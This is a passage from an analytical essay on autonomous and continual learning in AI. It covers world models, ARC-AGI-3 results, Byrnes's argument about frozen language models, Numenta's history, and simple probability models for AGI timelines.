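Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), has a much more powerful world model but learns less autonomously. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since revised, the model learned from 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, with every key press and mouse movement recorded. The agent first copied the players, then practised inside the model, using Minecraft-specific rewards learned from data that came with the recordings. The world model was accurate enough for the agent to improve without playing the real game. That is useful for a robot that might break things, but the agent can discover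 only what its world model already contains. If no player in the recordings tried something, the model's prediction of what would happen is a guess.

### Robots that start from language

Another group of robot models starts with a network already trained on pictures and text. Engineers extend it to produce motor commands and train it on demonstrations, in which people steer a robot through a task. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, this way from its Gemini 2.0 model. The company reported that the model could learn some short new tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. That is fast for a robot, but a toddler would usually need fewer.

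A robot of this kind has the advantage of general knowledge. It may recognize a banana before it has ever touched one, and people can give it instructions in words. But it depends on what people happened to demonstrate. Zholus and colleagues tested one such model, π0.5, on the same arm as their own. It succeeded in 53% of trials at picking up an object and placing it, about twice the rate of their largest model, but it never succeeded at simply lifting one. They suspect that the demonstrations rarely included the word "lift". π0.5 received written instructions while their model received a photograph, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, failing at the easier half of a task it can do suggests that π0.5 learned the demonstrated routine better than the individual actions in it.

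### The argument for experience

Most of these systems depend on recordings of people. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this dependence will hold AI back. Developers are using up the best human data, and a system that copies people can't easily discover what people don't know. An agent that learns from experience doesn't run out of data in the same way, because it reaches new situations and generates better data as it becomes more capable.

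Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trying to prove statements and having a program check the results. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over months or years, with rewards based on the measurable consequences of their actions. A fitness assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

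AlphaProof learned from a proof checker, which gives an immediate and reliable verdict. Heart rate is a harder reward to learn from because it changes slowly and for many reasons, including coffee, and an agent could lower it in ways the user wouldn't like. AlphaProof's success therefore shows how powerful experience is when the reward is easy to check, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks such as cooking or managing a career. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could correct the reward as they go, but this doesn't solve Byrnes's problem of building a good judge.

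Their argument supports the broad necessity claim, that a general learner must learn autonomously, but not the narrow one. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) even counts against part of Monty's design. It argues that methods with built-in human knowledge tend to lose in the long run to general methods that use more computation, and Monty's main head start is its built-in geometry.

### Games without instructions

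Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release, but the model can still learn within its context window, which is the text and images it can take into account at one time. For example, if someone explains an invented card game, the model can usually play it without any change to its weights.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this kind of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player receives no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

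According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition. The score rewards efficient learning. If first-time human players need $h$ actions on a level and the system needs $a$, the credit is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

so a system that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and a system can't make up for unfinished levels by being quick on the others.

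When the games came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day with two different harnesses, the programs that pass the game screens to the model and send back its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories.

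| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the model's reasoning effort made almost no difference, but whether it could keep its train of thought did matter. OpenAI had already reported a similar finding for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models and with the 0.50% in March. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

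With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. In a separate trial where Astra could write and run code, it built small programs for each game. For one maze with moving guards, it in effect built and tested a world model by writing a route-finder, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what it saw.

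Learning this way was expensive. The best run cost $18,817 for the 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What the games show about autonomous learning

Astra clearly passes the third test. It chose its own actions to find out how an unfamiliar world worked, and it learned from fewer actions than people did. Monty's choice between a mug and a soup can is a much simpler version of the same skill.

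The games test the other parts of autonomous learning less well. ARC Prize says that a top score doesn't prove a system is AGI, and that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Finding a hidden goal is harder than being given one, but the game's designer still chose the goal, so the test includes nothing like a child's choice between the mug and the spoon.

Prior knowledge also helps, and Astra has a great deal of it from human text. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played and found that they relied on what they already knew. It called for new tests that challenge familiar assumptions and require cumulative learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that some of the original difficulty had nothing to do with discovering rules. It rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models available when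 the best score was still 0.50%, finished every level. The text versions couldn't reproduce all the spatial puzzles, so they may have been easier in other ways too.

The largest gap concerns the second test. The one-year-old at breakfast still recognises the mug the next morning, but Astra's weights don't change when it plays a game, so it has to start again if someone deletes its notes and reasoning. A better test would have a model play hundreds of games over several weeks, repeat old ones without warning, and measure whether playing the early games made it faster at the later ones.

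### Can a frozen model keep learning?

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that longer context windows and better notes can't close that gap. He defines "real" continual learning as learning that permanently changes a system's weights and can keep building new ideas on earlier ones without limit, as when a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert over 20 years. He says no set of notes would let the 15-year-old skip those years.

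His argument starts with a neural network that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error:

1. The network improves because an algorithm changes its weights over millions of steps.
2. Suppose a transformer watches the whole process, learning to predict the network's next move. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights.
3. To go on improving as the network would have done, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing any weights of its own.
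4. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could manage this by finding the network's learning algorithm and running it. A real transformer can only find the closest match among the calculations that a transformer can perform.
5. So the only practical way to learn what the algorithm would learn is to run it, and that is no longer imitation.

Language models get most of their knowledge by imitating human text. Byrnes concludes that they can imitate a person who knows a subject, but not the process by which someone spends years developing a new one.

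Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose a language model were trained on text with every trace of the subject removed, then given several textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it would be unable to extend the ideas in them. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. A student's brain changes as she reads, so by chapter five she understands chapter one, whereas the model's weights stay the same and store nothing from the earlier chapters.

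### The replies

In the most developed reply, a commenter on the post argues that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. It can write down a partial insight in words that suit its own way of reading and start the next pass from there. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write better explanations for itself and to notice when one isn't working. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's notes are just more text it has to understand from scratch. His answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because the model could adapt its notes to its own confusion, which a textbook can't do.

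Another commenter disagrees with Byrnes about what limits the number of successive steps, arguing that the limit comes from the transformer's design and would apply however someone trained it. A network that carries a large internal state forward could in principle keep learning with fixed weights. One reader built a small network of this kind to imitate an algorithm for choosing among slot machines. The reader trained it on runs of 50 steps and reports that it kept learning successfully to step 100. Byrnes accepts that this is possible in principle, but doubts that anyone could train such a network to imitate a large-scale learning algorithm.

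Some researchers claim to have trained transformers that learn by trial and error within the context window. Byrnes suspects that these models mostly repeat what their teacher did in the recordings they were trained on. He proposes testing this by ending the recordings before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student beats the best performance in them. One commenter first thought that a published graph showed a student doing so, then agreed that he had misread it.

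The linear algebra experiment would be the best test of Byrnes's claim, but he says nobody has carried it out. Astra's games don't replace it, because their rules combine simple ideas about objects and space, and a player doesn't need to master one new concept to understand the next. Recent results in mathematics don't replace it either. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. That is more than many critics expected of a frozen model, but mathematicians had stated the problem and developed many of the relevant concepts long before.

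Even if Byrnes is right, a frozen model might be extremely useful without much new learning. The commenter who defended notes also argues that automating AI research may require few concepts that the models don't already have. Byrnes similarly argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do many eight-hour programming tasks by recombining what they knew, without learning anything in his sense.

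### Updating the weights after release

An alternative is to let the model's weights change. One commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026. It uses a second network trained to turn a document into a small set of weight changes, so a language model can learn the document's contents almost at once, without gradient descent. Another commenter cited SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a model writes its own training examples and then trains on them. In its developers' tests, the model still forgot some of what it had learned earlier after a series of these updates, so catastrophic forgetting remains a problem.

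*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research of this kind that learning through weight updates may be closer than most people assume. However, absorbing a document falls far short of mastering a new field. Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning because he is looking for new ways of thinking, and these methods mainly add information.

AI companies already provide a slow substitute for learning from experience by releasing new models. A company can train each new version on the successes and failures of earlier ones, so the series learns even though each model stays fixed. If the series counts as the learner, it partly meets the second test. However, people still select the data and start each round of training, and Dupoux and colleagues criticise this dependence on engineers.

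Byrnes expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually. He thinks it will be an explicit learning algorithm, written with standard deep-learning software and perhaps using gradient descent. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt frozen language models, but it doesn't favor cortical columns over other approaches.

### How the approaches compare

None of these systems passes all four tests, but deep learning has made at least some progress on each. Monty's clearest advantage is on the second test. Every approach is still weakest on the fourth.

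| Approach | Learns without labels | Learns from a stream without forgetting | Chooses its observations | Chooses what is worth learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 and related models | Yes | No, weights frozen after training | No, moves only to reach a goal | No |
| Earlier Dreamer agents | Yes, but need a reward | Partly, by rehearsing old experience | Yes, by acting | No, designers set the reward |
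| Dreamer 4 | Yes, but needs recorded actions and a reward | No, learns from a fixed set of recordings | No, human players chose them | No |
| Robot models built on language models | No, need demonstrations | No | Only to carry out an instruction | No |
| Language models with frozen weights | Yes, within the context window | Only while notes and context last | Yes, in ARC-AGI-3 | Partly, can infer a hidden goal |
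| Language models with weight updates | Partly | Not yet shown over long periods | Not shown | Partly, SEAL writes its own training examples |
| Monty | In a small trial, with many errors | Yes, in an easy test with labels | Yes, but only during recognition | No |

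## What the proponents have predicted, and how it turned out

Monty is about five years old, but the programme behind it is much older, and its leaders have made public predictions for most of its history. MIT Technology Review's *That's Not How My Brain Works* (1999) described Hawkins, then famous for the PalmPilot, as having the much larger ambition of finding out how the brain works. In 2002 he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute to develop a theory of the neocortex.

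### The promise of 2004

Hawkins developed the memory-prediction framework at the institute. It holds that the brain uses remembered sequences of events to predict what will come next. According to CIO Insight's *Emerging Tech*, he believed this was the missing link in creating truly intelligent machines. *On Intelligence* predicted in its subtitle that a better understanding of the brain would lead to such machines, but the subtitle set no deadline, so the prediction can't strictly be proven wrong.

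The book's chapter on the future was more specific. *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, lists the chapter's short-term possibilities as better speech recognition, better vision and smart cars. Phones now transcribe speech, software sorts photographs by what is in them, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Hawkins predicted these uses correctly, but engineers built them mostly with deep learning, which is not where he expected them to come from.

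*On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026), an engineer's summary of the book, gives it more credit. It points out that Hawkins made prediction the core of intelligence long before anyone trained a large language model to predict the next word, though it calls him "almost certainly wrong" about how to build an intelligent machine. Hawkins also deserves somewhat less credit for the emphasis on prediction, because Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was asking people to guess the next letter of English text in 1951, and many theories of the brain give prediction a central place.

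### What Hierarchical Temporal Memory delivered

Numenta turned the framework into software called Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM). In an interview quoted in *How to Build a Digital Brain* (2013), Hawkins said the company's product, Grok, used a network of 60,000 simulated neurons, about a millionth the size of a human brain. He was "very confident" that the network's memory for sequences was the core of how all intelligence works.

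Unlike Monty, HTM does simulate neurons. It arranges its cells in minicolumns, and all the cells in one minicolumn respond to the same input. The sequence memory works as follows:

1. Each input activates a small share of the minicolumns, typically about 2%.
2. If some cells in an active minicolumn had predicted the input, only those cells fire. If none had, every cell in the minicolumn fires.
3. The cells that fire strengthen their connections to cells that were active just before.
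4. Cells whose connections match the current activity now predict that they will fire next.

If the memory has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, it predicts D after A-B-C and Y after X-B-C. It can do this because the letter C activates the same minicolumns in both sequences but different cells within them. The memory learns while it runs, using a local rule and no back-propagation.

The same mechanism can detect anomalies, meaning unusual events in a stream of data. If $A_t$ is the set of minicolumns active at time $t$ and $P_{t-1}$ is the set the memory had predicted, the anomaly score is

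$$s_t = 1 - \frac{|P_{t-1} \cap A_t|}{|A_t|}$$

If 30 of 40 active minicolumns were predicted, the score is 0.25. A noisy stream produces high scores all the time, so the software also checks whether recent scores are unusual for that stream.

Numenta published a benchmark for this task in 2015, with 58 streams of data such as server loads, machine temperatures and demand for taxis. HTM scored about 70 out of 100, against about 40 for a simple statistical method that flags values far from the recent average. An outside entry to a contest Numenta ran scored almost exactly the same as HTM. Numenta had designed both the benchmark and its scoring, and in 2020 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised it along with several other benchmarks. They pointed out, for example, that the taxi data counted Thanksgiving and Christmas as anomalies but not Independence Day or Labor Day, so a program could lose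 points for flagging either of the last two.

In a 2016 study of sequence prediction, Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins reported that HTM predicted New York taxi demand about as accurately as an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network that was then standard. When they altered the traffic pattern partway through, HTM adapted faster than the LSTM, which they retrained at intervals on recent data. This is a real advantage, similar to Monty's resistance to forgetting. But the test used a single stream of numbers, and LSTMs could already handle much more complex tasks. Google began moving its translation service to LSTM networks that same year.

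HTM became a respectable tool for a narrow job, but nobody has shown that its sequence memory is the core of all intelligence. Monty doesn't include that memory and makes no predictions about change over time. The Thousand Brains Theory keeps a role for sequences but makes reference frames central. In 2013 Hawkins was confident about a part of the theory that is no longer central, which is a reason to be careful with similar confidence about reference frames.

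### "THE approach to AI"

*After nine years of research, Numenta finally has apps* (2014), a report on the company's open house, says that the software had taken longer than expected. *In Search of the Universal Algorithm* (2014), an interview published that September, predicts in its headline that Hawkins's approach "will become THE approach to AI". Hawkins himself may not have made so strong a claim, but it has not come true in the 12 years since.

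HTM looked less far-fetched as a route to general AI at the time. The Register (2014) recalled a report that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, had named two methods, HTM and Geoffrey Hinton's deep belief networks, in a 2010 talk on viable routes to general AI. Hawkins told The Register that the artificial neurons in Hinton's networks were "not even close" to the brain. He had a point about the biology. Deep belief networks soon went out of fashion, but other deep networks came to dominate the field even though their units were no more realistic, so likeness to the brain was a poor guide to which method would improve fastest.

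Numenta later put its knowledge of the brain to work on those same networks. Only a small fraction of the neurons in the neocortex are active at any moment, and most pairs of neurons have no connection. An artificial network can imitate this sparsity by setting most of its weights and activities to zero. If a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the activities remain, only about one multiplication in a hundred involves two non-zero numbers:

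$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

Ordinary hardware has trouble skipping scattered zeros, so Numenta's engineers packed several sparse sets of weights into one dense block. In *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021), Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad reported running networks up to 100 times faster on reconfigurable chips. Their best-known example was a small network that recognises spoken words, and its speedup may not carry over to a large language model.

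This is probably the company's clearest engineering success, and it did come from studying the brain. But the networks learned by gradient descent and had no reference frames, so the result supports sparsity without testing the theory of the cortical column. Hawkins was dismissing conventional networks in 2014, but by 2021 his company was working to make them more efficient.

### Flourish

The best-funded attempt to find the algorithm of the cortical column is now at Flourish, a company with no public link to Monty. Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded it in 2025. Reardon led the creation of Internet Explorer at Microsoft, then earned a doctorate in neuroscience and co-founded CTRL-labs, whose wristband turns nerve signals into computer commands. Meta bought CTRL-labs in 2019.

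Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Flourish was seeking money. By June, Flourish had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The full round is about 185 times the Gates Foundation's grant for Monty.

Flourish plans to study real neurons in its own laboratory using electron microscopes, with a focus on cortical columns among other things. It hopes to turn its findings into new AI software. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) gives a power target of 20 to 50 watts for the resulting system, Cortex AI. That is about as much as a laptop uses, and the human brain uses roughly 20 watts.

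Microscopes can show the brain's wiring, but wiring alone doesn't reveal the rule that changed it, as the MICrONS map of mouse cortex illustrates. Flourish will need experiments on living tissue, or a good guess, to get from a map to a learning algorithm. Before its funding round closed, The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* noted that the company had shown no working model, benchmark or product. In June, Tech Times still found no working system that matched the company's ambitions, and warned that there may be no single core algorithm to find.

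The founders give different timelines. In Steven Levy's June 2026 Wired article, Reardon hopes for the main result in five years, while Williams speaks of seven to ten. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who advises the company, told Levy he was "not convinced that it's going to work". His doubt deserves more weight than a competitor's would, because an adviser has little reason to understate the project's chances.

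### Forecasts that are still open

In an interview in about 2020, Hawkins guessed that within 20 years researchers would understand the brain well enough to copy its principles into AGI. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come from a new type of AI, not from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he wrote that he tends to say it is 5 to 25 years away, but that nobody knows.

| Forecaster | Made | What should happen | Falls due |
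|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins | About 2020 | Researchers understand the brain well enough to build AGI on its principles | About 2040 |
| Byrnes | 2025 | A new type of AI, closer to the brain, arrives | 2030 to 2050 |
| Reardon | 2026 | Flourish gets its main result | About 2031 |
| Williams | 2026 | The same, on a slower schedule | 2033 to 2036 |

The forecasts are about different events. Flourish could identify a cortical algorithm in 2031 and still need years to build a general learning system with it. Byrnes's forecast would be correct even if the new type of AI had nothing to do with cortical columns.

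When an interviewer pressed him in early 2026, Byrnes gave no new date and said only that the new type of AI would come sooner or later. He used to say that language models would plateau, but he has stopped using the word because they keep improving in many ways. He admitted that, if forced to guess in advance, he would probably have underestimated what they can now do. He still expects them to fall short of people at building up new fields of knowledge over years. The interview shows that someone with a detailed theory of what language models lack had trouble predicting how far they would get without it.

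### What rate of success the record suggests

Two decades have passed without a brain-inspired general system that can compete with mainstream AI. That should lower anyone's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough in a given year. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to put a number on it. After $n$ attempts with $s$ successes, the rule gives the probability that the next attempt succeeds as

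$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If each year since *On Intelligence* counts as an attempt, there have been $n = 22$ attempts and $s = 0$ successes, so the probability of success in the next year is 1/24, or about 4%. When $s = 0$, the probability of at least one success in the next $k$ years is $k/(n+k+1)$, or about 30% over ten years.

The answer depends heavily on when the counting starts:

| First year counted from | Failed years | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
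|---|---|---|---|
| Mountcastle's essay, 1978 | 48 | 2% | 17% |
| *On Intelligence*, 2004 | 22 | 4% | 30% |
| Start of work on Monty, 2021 | 5 | 14% | 63% |

Counting from 1978 includes many years in which hardly anyone was trying to build such a machine, and counting from 2021 ignores 17 years of earlier work by the same founder. Starting in 2004 is the most defensible choice, but the rule has other faults. It implies a one-in-two chance of success in the first year, which nobody would have believed in 2004. It also assumes that success must come eventually, but the theory may never produce a general system if it is wrong about the cortex, or if it is right but useless for engineering.

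A slightly more careful calculation separates the question of whether the idea can work from the question of how fast. Suppose that in 2004 someone gave the idea a 50% chance of being workable, and thought that a small team with a workable idea would have a 3% chance of success each year. The probability that such a team would fail for 22 years in a row is

$$0.97^{22} \approx 0.51$$

An unworkable idea is certain to fail, so the record halves the odds in favour of the idea, and the probability that it works falls from 50% to about 34%. The chance of success in the next year is then 34% of 3%, or about 1%. If the team had been large and well funded enough to have a 10% chance each year, the same record would cut the odds to about a tenth of what they were. Slow progress by a small, poorly funded team is therefore only weak evidence against its idea.

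Byrnes gives another reason to discount the lack of results. He compares a future brain-like system to a rocket and language models to aeroplanes. A better heat tile for a rocket doesn't improve an aeroplane. Likewise, useful parts of the brain-like system could already exist without having any commercial value. This is possible, but the argument fits an unfinished theory better than it fits HTM and Monty, which are complete programs that people can run. If they contained most of a general learning algorithm, their range of abilities would probably have grown faster.

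More money should raise the rate, though by less than Flourish's budget suggests. In 2009 Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project was simulating a rat's cortical column in detail, said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he helped start, spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023 and did not produce one. It had broader aims than Flourish and wasn't mainly looking for a learning algorithm, but it had the money that Numenta lacked.

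An annual chance of between 1% and 4% seems fair given all this, and Flourish is a reason to lean towards the upper end. SiliconANGLE reports that the company intends to put a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices in the nearer future, which offers a way to check this estimate before 2031. If that model can learn from months of use without forgetting, and outside researchers can trace the ability to something Flourish found in the cortex, 4% will be too low.

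## How a second route to general learning changes a forecast

An annual chance of 1% to 4% adds up to between 10% and 34% over ten years. How much this changes a forecast depends on whether present methods, meaning large language models and the systems companies build around them, would get there anyway. For any chosen date, the forecast needs three numbers:

- $A$ is the chance that present methods produce a general learning system by that date, if they can ever produce one.
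- $B$ is the chance that the new route produces one by that date.
- $n$ is the chance that present methods can't get there without the new route.

With probability $1-n$, either route could work, and nobody has a general learning system by the date only if both fail. With probability $n$, only the new route could work. The overall chance is therefore

$$P = (1-n)\,[1-(1-A)(1-B)] + nB$$

The table shows $P$ for a date ten years away, with $A$ set to 0.6 for illustration. Its two values of $B$ roughly match the ends of the range above. If AI research assistants sped up the search, the forecast could move from the first column to the second.

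| Chance that present methods can't get there ($n$) | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.478 | 0.594 |
| 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The sufficiency claim raises $B$, which brings the expected date forward, while the necessity claim raises $n$, which pushes it back. The second effect can be much larger. If it is certain that present methods can work, adding a new route with a 10% chance of success lifts the forecast only from 0.60 to 0.64, because language models would have succeeded anyway in most cases where the new route does. If it is certain that present methods can't work, the forecast drops to 0.10.

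Now consider someone who trusted language models completely and put the chance at 0.60. A proponent of brain-inspired learning persuades her that $B$ is 0.1 and that language models might be a dead end. Her forecast falls below 0.60 as soon as $n$ exceeds about 7%. In general, the break-even value is the odds of the new route divided by the odds of present methods:

$$n^* = \frac{B/(1-B)}{A/(1-A)}$$

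With $B$ at 0.3, the break-even value is 29%. So a proponent will often lengthen people's timelines if he persuades them both that the new route is promising and that language models will fail.

The values of $n$ and $B$ also have to refer to the same new route. LeCun's and Byrnes's doubts support only the broad claim that some new learning method is needed, whereas Monty's record concerns one particular method, based on cortical columns. If a reader takes $n = 0.5$ from the doubters and $B = 0.02$ from Monty's slow progress, the formula gives 0.31. That result wrongly assumes that if language models fail, only cortical columns can replace them. If any new learning method would do, and the chance of finding one is 0.3, the formula gives 0.51.

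### What the assumption of independence hides

Multiplying $(1-A)$ by $(1-B)$ assumes that the two routes fail independently. But a chip shortage or a government pause would slow both, and cheaper computing would help both. With $n = 0$, the forecast would be 0.60 if the new route succeeded only in cases where language models also did, and 0.70 if it succeeded only in cases where they failed. Assuming independence gives 0.64, so the error is fairly small.

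A bigger problem is that the formula uses the same $B$ whether or not present methods can work. If language models stalled, companies would move money and researchers to the alternatives. If $n = 0.3$ and $B$ is 0.1 when language models can work but 0.4 when they can't, the forecast is 0.568 instead of 0.478.

AI research assistants could have the opposite pattern, helping least when the new route is needed most, if language models lack the kind of learning that original research requires. The table assumes that they raise $B$ to 0.3 whether or not present methods can work. If they raise it only to 0.15 where present methods can't work, the forecast is 0.549 instead of 0.594. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects language models to help find the next type of AI, but only as earlier research tools did. He compares them to PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

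The two routes might also merge. A reply below Byrnes's post argues that developers would probably combine an early, weak version of a new method with language models. It would then be unclear which route had succeeded, and progress might look like a change in the slope of the existing trend.

### Evidence that present methods will be enough

The case for a low $n$ rests mainly on the speed of recent progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 it estimated this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is rising by about 15 points a year. ARC-AGI-3 scores also jumped between March and September 2026.

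AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by about 1.7. Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

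People who expected slower progress have mostly been wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

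Results from real work are less impressive. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. An assistant that can manage only short tasks may still speed up the people who use it, so these data are consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. But they make it less safe to infer from a long benchmark horizon that an AI can work alone for weeks.

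Using these trends to estimate $n$ has a further problem. Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that language models could keep improving, as chess engines do, and still lack something people have. Rising scores can't do much to settle the dispute if both sides predict them. They lower the estimate of $n$ only when the task requires the ability that the doubters say is missing. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to requiring it than most benchmarks do, and speeding up AI research may come closer still.

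### Evidence that something is missing

The doubters agree that language models have limits, but they expect different replacements. LeCun thinks the first general systems may well use deep learning, though not language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, expects deep learning combined with something else.

Byrnes takes the firmest position, writing in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He says he is stating this opinion without defending it, but the post contains relevant evidence. Companies now train their models heavily by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model may learn only whether its final answer was right from a long attempt at such a problem, whereas it learns something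 from every word of text it imitates. Byrnes estimates that even if half the training computation went into reinforcement learning, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model absorbs. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and Go and surpassed centuries of human knowledge within days.

However, a small amount of information can make a large difference. In a comment below the post, Byrnes imagines a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model with a 10% chance of getting each step right will practically never solve it. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time:

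$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20} \qquad\qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Byrnes argues that the trained model hasn't found a new kind of solution, since the untrained model could already take each step. That may be true, but a forecast depends on what the system can do. If enough such small improvements together produce a general learner, $n$ is low even if language models never learn as people do.

Byrnes also offered Liron a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people. He doubts that they would keep building new knowledge on top of old, as humanity did when it invented language, science and technology. Nobody can run this experiment, but it shows how much he thinks language models lack.

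Others see the same gap, and some expect it to close sooner. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more modestly that better notes and longer context windows will make today's models quite useful learners during 2026 and 2027. Its own example shows that these models still had far to go, since one kept bringing up a note about an apple when it was irrelevant, though another sensibly ignored it.

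Someone can believe that AI is missing pieces and still expect AGI soon, as Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, does. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved in April 2026. By October he expected AGI in two or three years, down from the five to ten years he gave the previous December. He may think that $n$ in the formula is high, but he must also think that $B$ is high, because he expects researchers to supply the missing pieces very soon.

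For a system that can learn most of what people can learn, $n$ between 0.2 and 0.4 seems reasonable. The doubters have identified a real weakness, and no published test shows that language models have overcome it. But the doubters haven't proved that the weakness is permanent, and their general expectations about AI have often been too low. For an AI that only automates AI research, $n$ should be lower, since much of that work may need few new concepts.

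The choice of $n$ matters more to people who trust the current trend. If $A$ is 0.9 instead of 0.6, and $B$ is 0.1, raising $n$ from 0 to 0.3 cuts the forecast from 0.91 to 0.67.

### What published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts by extrapolating present methods. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains a simple version of its model, based on coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that it would have to reach 20 before a company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up its AI. The time needed is

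$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which, counting from August 2026, gives a date in about May 2028. Nothing in the calculation represents a new paradigm, meaning a basically different kind of AI, and nothing represents a missing ability that would stop the doubling.

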